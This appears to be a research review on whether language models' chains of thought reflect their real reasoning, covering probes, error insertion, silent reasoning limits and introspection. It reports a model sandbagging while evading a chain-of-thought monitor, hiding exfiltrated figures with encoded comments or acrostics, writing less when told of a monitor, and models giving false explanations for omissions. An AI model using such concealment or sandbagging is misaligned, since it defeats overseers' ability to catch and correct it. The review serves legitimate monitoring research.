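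Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU, where most questions call for recall, the probe and the forced answers matched the final answer early on, and the monitor did so later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA whose questions take several steps, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers also compared how steeply the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the text went on. A difference of zero means that both rose at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

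Two MMLU questions illustrate this. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe had given one option over 90% before the reasoning began, and its prediction did not change. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe at first favoured the answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 mentioned the difference between the versions, and its text and the probe's prediction changed together.

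The forced answers are stronger evidence than the probe that the later text was unnecessary, because they show that the model could already give its answer. A successful probe shows only that the answer was predictable. The gap between probe and monitor depends partly on their instructions, since the probe always had to pick an option and the monitor could report that the text did not yet indicate a final answer. The gap therefore measures how long the model's answer was missing from the text.

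Signs of doubt in the text are somewhat related to the probe's confidence in the model's answer. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from R1, that confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. About 2% of steps in these responses contained a reconsideration, a sudden realization or a change of course, compared with 4.5% in the others. But Boppana and colleagues could not reliably match individual moments of doubt to shifts in the probe's output. R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to follow such shifts, while gpt-oss-120b's changes of course tended to come before them, and the results depended heavily on how many steps the researchers allowed between a shift and a sign of doubt.

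Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for a single turning point. They cut the reasoning after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it then preferred. With $p_i$ for that confidence after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

The tasks were two sets of mathematics problems, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually reached its answer suddenly. Gemma 4 26B often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the reasoning after that point looked like hesitation or rechecking.

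Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task, which seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Scalena and colleagues dropped every case in which the model answered correctly without written reasoning, and those cases make easy recall look so different from hard reasoning.

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and discarded the text after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the text before it intact, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. With 50% of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the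 second condition left the decisive steps intact. The later text also has some effect on the answer, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a broader survey of nine open models and seven benchmarks, using a cruder measure. At each step, they checked whether the activations already favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they recorded, 58.0% came at steps where the internal signal had stopped changing but the model was still writing. Swapping in other text at such steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

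The 61.9% figure deserves little weight. An activation counts as committed once it gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3, which could easily happen when the probability is split between two options. Agreement on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was 0.895 for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, 0.193 for the one with 14 billion and 0.897 for the one with 32 billion. Differences this large within one model family probably come from the measure as much as from the models.

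Sometimes the outcome is partly predictable before the model writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models questions with and without hints. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway. They discarded every response that mentioned the hint. Probes on the activations before the first word of reasoning predicted motivated responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did from the whole text, and probes on the activations at the end did better.

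A stronger monitor might close the gap, because GPT-5-nano is a small model and the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same benchmarks. An early prediction doesn't prove an early decision either, because the probe may be detecting that the model is unsure and therefore easy to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. These probes were accurate at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle and improved again towards the end. For two of the models, the probes at the end identified the hinted option over 86% of the time even when the model had not followed the hint, so the activations can keep a record of a hint that didn't decide the answer.

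### Harder questions and larger models

Errors inserted into the reasoning also change the answer more often on hard questions than on easy ones. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that the open model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (86.5% accuracy without the inserted error), 22.3% on MMLU (74.8% accuracy) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (57.9% accuracy).

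The kinds of error used on the mathematics problems differed from those used on the other two sets, which could explain part of this difference. Jia and Mu therefore tried the same kinds of error on easy and hard tasks. Wrong numbers carried through to the answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic of BIG-Bench Hard, so the task mattered far more than the type of error.

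"Difficulty" here means how often the model gets such questions right, which is different from how many steps a question takes. Among the MMLU subjects, errors in the written reasoning carried through to the answer least often in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often in "global facts" (53.7%). Recalling a fact takes few steps, but a model that is unsure of it will tend to accept the written reasoning. Some of the dependence on written reasoning in these experiments may therefore simply reflect the model's uncertainty.

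In a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, far fewer errors carried through to the answer, which Jia and Mu attribute to the model's training to check its own work. They could not firmly say how often models ignored an error and how often they corrected it, because the result depended on the instructions given to the judge. Among cases in which the error did not change the answer, the share that the judge counted as silently ignored ranged from 4% to 89%. When a reasoning model's answer stays the same, the model may therefore have read the flawed step carefully and corrected it.

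If models depend on their written reasoning mainly when a task is hard for them, better models should depend on it less. Lanham and colleagues found this pattern in 2023. On seven of their eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than it changed the answers of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, the reasoning mattered less as models grew and more as the sums got longer.

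Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found the opposite on a task that models could not do without writing out the steps. Four letters sit in four boxes, and the model must write the new arrangement after each swap. Suppose the model has correctly written B A C D, and Xin changes this to B C A D. If the next instruction swaps boxes 1 and 2, a model that relies on its text will write C B A D, while one that has tracked the arrangement internally will write A B C D. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered text through to the final answer 16% to 18% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the largest, with 14 billion.

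Small models often fail to follow an edit because they cannot track the swaps. Across 25 models, the correlation between reliance on the text and accuracy at the steps was 0.99. But reliance still rose with size when Xin counted only the problems where a model's own steps had been correct. The two results on size are compatible because large models could often answer most of the 2023 tasks without writing. A better model relies less on its text for such tasks, but it gets better at using the text for tasks it cannot do otherwise.

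### Must necessary reasoning appear in the text?

The box task is a clear example of the argument behind the coded-hint experiments, which is that if a model needs to write in order to solve a problem, its reasoning will appear in the text. The argument rests on the fixed number of layers in a forward pass. Attention does not remove this limit, because at earlier text positions a layer can use only what the layers below it computed. Only a written token can carry a result back to the bottom layer, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text.

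Without writing out their reasoning, all the capable models in Xin's study performed at chance on problems with four or more swaps. Their mean accuracy was 4.1%, compared with 4.2% for guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. This fits the general conclusion that Emmons and colleagues had reached in 2025, that models struggle to evade a monitor when the task requires them to reason in writing.

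How long a problem must be to require written reasoning depends on the model. With two swaps and no writing, accuracy was 9% for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model tested and 58% for the largest. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the limit of four swaps is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

The argument requires the text to carry the intermediate results, but the text could do so in a code that readers can't understand. The 2023 model passed the paraphrasing test, which checks for such a code, but it had not been trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. A reassuring result would have to come from current reasoning models, preferably ones whose training gave them an incentive to hide their reasoning.

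The argument also applies better to a model's calculations than to its motives. In Lindsey and colleagues' trigonometry example, the model wrote out a full derivation but left out that it had worked backwards from the hinted answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues offer some evidence against the simplest version of the argument. In their data, the internal signal and the text tended to agree less on tasks where written reasoning improved accuracy more. Taken at face value, this means that models often settle on an answer early in the tasks where writing helps. This is hard to judge because the study uses a loose threshold for commitment, and a model may lean towards the right answer early but still need the text to reach it reliably. The forced answers in *Reasoning Theater*, which measure what answer the model can give at each point, fit the argument better.

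### Steps that look important

Even when a text carries the reasoning, a reader may not be able to tell which parts mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry solution in which the model twice writes, in similar sentences, that it may have made an error. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual answer does not change. The second time, it finds a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

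To measure a step's importance, Du and colleagues restarted the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. With $V(s)$ for that rate given the text $s$ so far, and $Q(s,a)$ for the rate once step $a$ follows, the step's importance is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

They call a step consequential if it shifts the rate by more than 10 percentage points in either direction. Such steps were rare in the mathematical reasoning of the small Qwen3 models they studied, and even rarer on easy problems. Language models asked to identify these steps from the text did better than a simple baseline, but well below the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model to identify them helped a lot on solutions with wrong answers, but only a little on correct ones.

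Their measure finds steps that raise the success rate, but a step can be essential without raising it. A model that always multiplies long numbers correctly when it writes out its working has a success rate near 100% from the start, so no step raises the rate, yet the model might fail completely without writing out the steps. They found that larger models and longer thinking raised accuracy mostly through problems on which the success rate was high from the first step, and concluded that these problems were effectively solved before the response began. That conclusion goes too far, because the restarted models still wrote out their reasoning, and a high rate at the start shows only that doing so reliably worked.

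### The tests agree only in part

Zaman and Srivastava ran other tests on chains of thought that had failed the hint test. For Llama-3.2-3B, up to 60% passed the filler test, meaning the answer changed when dots replaced the reasoning. At least half of those eligible for the unlearning test passed it. A small Gemma model did comparatively well on the filler test but badly on the unlearning test.

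They then measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the text. Let $p(P, C)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $P$ and chain of thought $C$, and let $P_h$ and $C_h$ be the versions with the hint. Averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(P_h, C) - p(P, C), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(P, C_h) - p(P, C).$$

Measuring the direct effect means adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning. Measuring the indirect effect means removing the hint but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, although none of the reasoning mentioned the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was an answer hidden in metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when it was a pattern of black squares.

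Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the reasoning was more than an after-the-fact story. It did influence the answer, but a rationalization can do that too. If a model argues for B because a professor favours B, the same argument will push the model towards B when someone pastes it under a prompt that never mentions the professor. The experiment shows that the text affects the answer, but not whether it gives the real reason.

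Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, asked whether improving a model on one test of faithfulness improves it on others. They scored several chains of thought per question on one test, trained the model to prefer the best to the worst, and then ran the other tests. Among the tests that use truncation, added mistakes, paraphrasing or filler, training for one raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. Chance alone would give about 36 on each. Training for the unlearning test improved the other scores more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and many of the gains were small. Still, the results should have agreed much better if all these tests measured one underlying quality, so a claim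 that a model's reasoning is "faithful" means little unless it names the test used.

### Explanation or evidence?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues object mainly to people treating a chain of thought as an explanation without checking it. They used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and they estimate that 21.7% rest a central claim on the text revealing how the model works. Among medical papers, the figure was 14 of 35. They ask researchers who make such claims to test faithfulness and report the results, and they want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring.

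In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues defend the text as evidence about a model's behaviour. According to Xin, they see monitoring it as a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. Zaman and Srivastava note that Korbak's group also warns against relying on the text alone and wants ways to check it against the model's internals. The two camps therefore recommend much the same practice and differ mostly in what they need from the text. Those who want an explanation need the actual causes of an answer, and one missing cause can spoil it, while those who want a monitor can find the text useful if it helps catch some bad behaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed.

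Barez and colleagues narrow the gap further by distinguishing two kinds of failure. When a model uses a shortcut that it does not mention, they consider the text incomplete but still useful if someone validates it. When a hint decides the answer but the model justifies it on other grounds, they call the text actively misleading. Zaman and Srivastava would reply that the hint's absence from the text does not by itself show which of these has happened. They are right, and Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem. But a doctor reading a model's fluent justification for a diagnosis cannot tell either, and if the model could have recalled the diagnosis immediately, the text may have contributed little to it. The case for monitoring is strongest when a model has to write out a long plan in order to carry it out.

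## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

A model that can work out more of a plan silently has to write out less of it, and the amount models can work out silently has grown quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can immediately answer many questions that earlier models could answer only after reasoning in writing.

### How writing extends a forward pass

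If each layer carries out one step, a model with $L$ layers can take at most $L$ steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. Each written token allows another $L$, so the longest possible sequence after $T$ written tokens is

$$D = (T+1)\,L.$$

A model with 50 layers could take at most 50 steps without writing and at most 5,050 after writing 100 tokens. The actual numbers may be lower, because a single useful step may take several layers. The models that failed Xin's box task at four silent swaps had dozens of layers, so a model can get better at silent reasoning by making better use of the layers it already has.

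### The step between Dallas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized the connection between the two cities, or it might first have worked out that the state is Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one output token.

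A model's individual neurons are hard to use for such a diagram because many of them have several unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for part of each layer that uses 30 million "features" to approximate what the neurons do. Only a few features are active at a time, and many features respond to one recognizable concept, such as Texas. The active features are the points of the diagram, and the lines between them show how strongly each one raises or lowers another's activity. The researchers then removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

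In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model towards naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is the best evidence for the two-step route, since a memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced the capital of California.

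Attribution graphs leave out a lot, so a model may have taken a step that its graph does not show. The replacement does not reproduce the original activations exactly, and the graph includes the difference as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. In the trigonometry problem with the hinted answer, the graph showed the model working backwards from the hint, but not why it attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are their successes.

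The method can also reveal plans for text the model has not yet written. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and changing them there changed how the second line ended. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

### Two routes to 95

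The graph for 36 + 59 contains two parallel calculations. The first estimates the size of the answer. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The second finds the last digit exactly. Its features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes as before. The model's explanation was a confabulation, meaning that it was fluent but false. Training did not require the model's explanations to match its calculations, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do addition through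 a separate process.

The schoolbook method is sequential because the tens digit depends on the carry. The model's two calculations can run in parallel, which suits a forward pass because it has few sequential steps but can do a lot of computation at each one.

The model also uses this arithmetic when nobody has asked for a sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year of the volume. It predicted 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

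### Meaningless text that helps

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, give a model more positions at which to compute. Each layer can work on part of the problem at a filler position, and later positions can use the result through attention. This allows more work in parallel but no extra steps in sequence, because fixed filler tokens can't carry results back to the bottom layer. The filler must come after the question because no position can attend to later text.

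Older models did not benefit from filler tokens. Lanham found in 2023 that filler dots had no effect, and *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reported the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. In 2024, researchers showed that filler could match a written chain of thought on certain tasks, so the architecture itself did not prevent models from benefiting.

Later models benefit from extra tokens in the prompt without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer 907 mostly easy competition problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right. When the prompt also counted from 1 to 300 after the problem, it got 51%, and stating the problem five times instead of once had the same effect. Dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as counting. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, stating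 the problem ten times raised the score from 46% to 60%.

Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to improve measurably, so the ability existed for well over a year before Greenblatt reported it. The ability also varies between models. For Gemini 3 Pro, repeating the arithmetic problems raised the score from 53% to 68%, but counting to 100 lowered it to 32%. Greenblatt's results are also consistent with the extra positions helping only with arithmetic.

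Ordinary sentences also provide extra positions, which is a concern for a monitor. A model could in principle work on one thing while writing about another, as long as the hidden work did not need many sequential steps.

### Questions with several steps

To see how many dependent steps a model can take silently, Subramani wrote 24 prompts for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and told both models to answer at once. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 attempts by each model. One group of questions asked for a chemical element. Its atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor who gave a capital city's airport its name. The versions differed in how they identified the city:

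| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm replaced by "the birth city of Albert Einstein" | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls with each added link, as expected if it were working through the steps. Guessing could explain some of Sol's score on the easiest version, because surnames have a limited range of lengths, but it could not explain Astra's 100%. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of them need uncommon facts, and Sol's at two or three.

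This was an informal test with 20 or 50 attempts per prompt, and many attempts at one question are little evidence of how a model would do on others. But Subramani had just made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training. Neither model could decode a short message in an unfamiliar cipher from one example.

Astra can follow longer chains when each step is simple. On a test of chained lookups, it correctly answered all 1,000 questions, which had up to ten steps each, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly.

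### Silent work measured in minutes

To compare different kinds of task, researchers ask how long each one takes a person. They fit a curve for the probability $p$ that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + a\log t)}}.$$

The slope $a$ is negative because longer tasks are harder. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half, so $\log t_{50} = -b/a$. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the horizon for answers without a chain of thought had doubled roughly every year and had reached about three minutes with GPT-5.5.

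Astra then broke the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured 30.9 minutes for Astra on mathematics and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

The measurement failed in a different way when Ward's team ran its own, broader set of tests on Astra. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few failed tasks to fit the curve well, and the estimated horizon was 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's performance barely varied gave an estimate of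 9 minutes.

A reader objected that the imaginary benchmarks had no evidence behind them. Astra probably could not do a day's work silently, so assuming a score of zero on the longest tasks is reasonable. But the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary, and the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours across the versions the team tried. The team's best guess of 15 to 40 minutes is therefore only a rough range.

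Scores on individual tests are firmer evidence of a jump. From GPT-5.5 to Astra, silent accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 28% to 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract pattern puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it rose from 1% to 55%. Accuracy on Sudoku rose only from 25% to 31%. Astra still benefited from filler, and counting to 500 added 12 percentage points to its score on competition mathematics.

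A horizon of 30 minutes does not mean Astra can silently make any plan that would take a person 30 minutes. Subramani points out that it fails questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. Some mathematics problems take people a long time because they require a lot of calculation, much of which a model can do in parallel. The number of steps is a better guide than minutes for a plan in which each decision depends on the one before.

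### A less revealing chain of thought

OpenAI also found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect Astra's behaviour from its chain of thought. In its standard tests, Astra performed a task and a monitor answered a question about what it had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding problem. The score combines the monitor's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases it catches, with its true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent cases it clears:

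$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but scores zero.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor could read only the chain of thought. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length, but two tests still showed a difference. One of them gave the model a patient's opinion on a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may also have been better at interpreting Sol's style than Astra's.

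Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of this was real progress, because Astra's final answers mentioned the hint more often on two tests. On another test, Astra was simply worse at hiding information. When told to smuggle out confidential figures, it usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

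OpenAI then tested whether the models could control what they wrote in their chains of thought. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about the text 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The question needed only recall, so Astra could answer it without reasoning in writing.

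Astra could also use this control to hide bad behaviour. OpenAI asked both models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught under 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers but nearly all of Sol's.

Sometimes Astra became harder to monitor without being told to hide anything. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the chain of thought detected every successful attack until OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was present. Astra then wrote much less, and some successful attacks included no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

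Astra could not hide long calculations from a monitor that had access to the full record. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them secretly while doing a programming job and to hide the answer in the code. Astra solved some of them, but the monitor always detected the mathematics. This supports the argument that reasoning too long for a forward pass has to appear in the text. That constraint gives little protection against simple sandbagging, however, which Subramani guesses takes no more than about three steps.

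OpenAI has not established why Astra changed, but it is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalize the content of the chain of thought to any significant degree. Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, and this growth was correlated with its ability to work without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company might have to add activation monitoring or find ways to make models write more (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

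### Models that loop

A different architecture could remove the need to write down intermediate results. Coconut, an experimental method from 2024, feeds the activation at the end of one forward pass into the next in place of a token. The model can then carry a long series of results forward without producing text, so the limit of $L$ steps no longer applies.

A looped transformer, which is a smaller change, runs some of its layers more than once before producing each token. If a block of $k$ layers runs $r$ times, the number of steps available rises from $L$ to $L + (r-1)k$. Raschka explains that the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it an effective depth of 44. Looping is attractive to developers because it adds depth without adding parameters.

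*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Astra uses loops in part of its architecture. Astra still writes a chain of thought, which AISI could generally understand, and Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Kahn's claim that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer would be true of a model that did all its reasoning in loops, but it isn't true of Astra. *What Is a Looped Transformer?* quotes Pachocki as putting the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

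Several experts Kahn interviewed or quoted worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard with technical specifications.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that Astra's architecture does not explain its greater control over its chain of thought. Subramani is less willing to rule out looping as a cause of the jump in silent reasoning. A model may store the fact it needs for its second step in an early layer, which the computation has already passed when the first step is done. A loop gives the model another chance to look the fact up, so even a modest increase in depth might allow many more steps. OpenAI has not published a direct test, which would compare Astra with a model trained the same way but without loops.

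## Will a model say what it left out if it is asked or trained to?

The easiest way to recover a missing reason is to ask the model for it. If a model switches its answer to C after someone adds metadata pointing to C, a user can ask why it chose C. This requires no access to the activations and can be done even with models whose developers withhold the raw reasoning. But it is hard to know whether the reply is true.

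### Asking afterwards

A model answers a follow-up question by continuing the conversation, which usually suggests a plausible reason for its earlier answer. The model may simply infer that reason, as any other reader of the transcript could. Attention gives it access to its activations at earlier positions, so it could in principle report its reasoning more accurately, but ordinary training does little to encourage this. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, which fitted its answer but was not how it had computed the sum.

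The model may also have access to the true reason but give a different one. Developers train models to be agreeable and inoffensive, and this training can favour respectable explanations over accurate ones.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested follow-up questions about omissions whose reasons they had supplied themselves. They asked three open models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each question, there was one item that the models included over 99% of the time, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out, and the model continued as if the sentence were its own. The sentence gave a reason that was either "extreme" (hatred of humans) or "plausible" (for example,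 that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name). Finally, they asked the model why it had left the item out.

| Model | Item still listed (extreme / plausible) | Inserted reason disclosed (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The inserted sentences clearly affected the lists, but the models usually gave other explanations for the omission, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Qwen3-235B restated the inserted reason 71% of the time when it was respectable and 18% of the time when it was hateful. The hateful reason was almost as memorable, so forgetting cannot be the main problem for this model. One of the rare disclosures described an emotionally charged instruction in the model's private thinking.

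These rates probably understate how much the models disclosed. A reply counted only if it restated the inserted reason and attributed it to the model's own decision. Hao and colleagues also report one follow-up reply for every altered run, apparently including runs where the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. If all of R1's disclosures came from runs that omitted the item, its rate would be 63% instead of 35% for plausible reasons, but still only 7% for extreme ones.

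During the false explanations, Qwen3-8B's activations had correlations of up to 0.56 with a direction associated with sycophancy and up to 0.41 with one associated with dishonesty. These are the highest values across many questions, so they are weak evidence that the model was deceiving anyone. A model that declines to repeat "I hate humans" may also be following its training against hateful statements, which is a different fault from concealing a plan of its own.

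### Can a model observe itself?

An honest answer to a follow-up question is useful only if the model has some access to what happened inside it. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested for such access by asking a model to predict its own outputs and asking a second model, trained on examples of the first model's behaviour, to predict them too. The first model's predictions were more accurate, as Hase and Potts (2026) recount in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, which suggests that it used something beyond the examples. But a model can predict its answer by starting to compute it, without knowing what leads it to that answer.

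A stricter test is to change something inside the model and see whether its report changes too. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, with experiments first published in 2025. To count as introspection, a model's description of its internal state must be accurate, depend on that state, and not be something the model could infer from its own earlier output. The model must also register that it is in the state, not just produce a word that the state makes likely. Lindsey could test this last requirement only indirectly.

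The method is a form of steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations. To make a vector for "all caps", Lindsey subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

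Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength for the injection. They almost never reported an injection when there was none. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may make up further details, such as how intense the thought felt.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the problem of missing reasons. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also added a "bread" vector to its activations before the reply. Claude's account of its intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, and altering those activations could make the account false.

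### Replications and false memories

Other researchers have since reproduced the detection result in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of moderately strong injections and both detected and named 4.6%, with no false alarms. Before it was trained as an assistant, the same model answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. Another open model could tell whether there was an injection only after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and not after training to imitate good replies.

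The low detection rates partly reflect the model's tendency to answer no. Removing a direction in Gemma's activations that is linked to refusing requests raised detection to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. In a separate experiment, a single vector trained to improve the reports raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not included in the training, without adding false alarms.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found signs of the injection in a model's internal scores, although the model denied it in its sampled answers. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised detection in that study from 0.3% to 39.9%.

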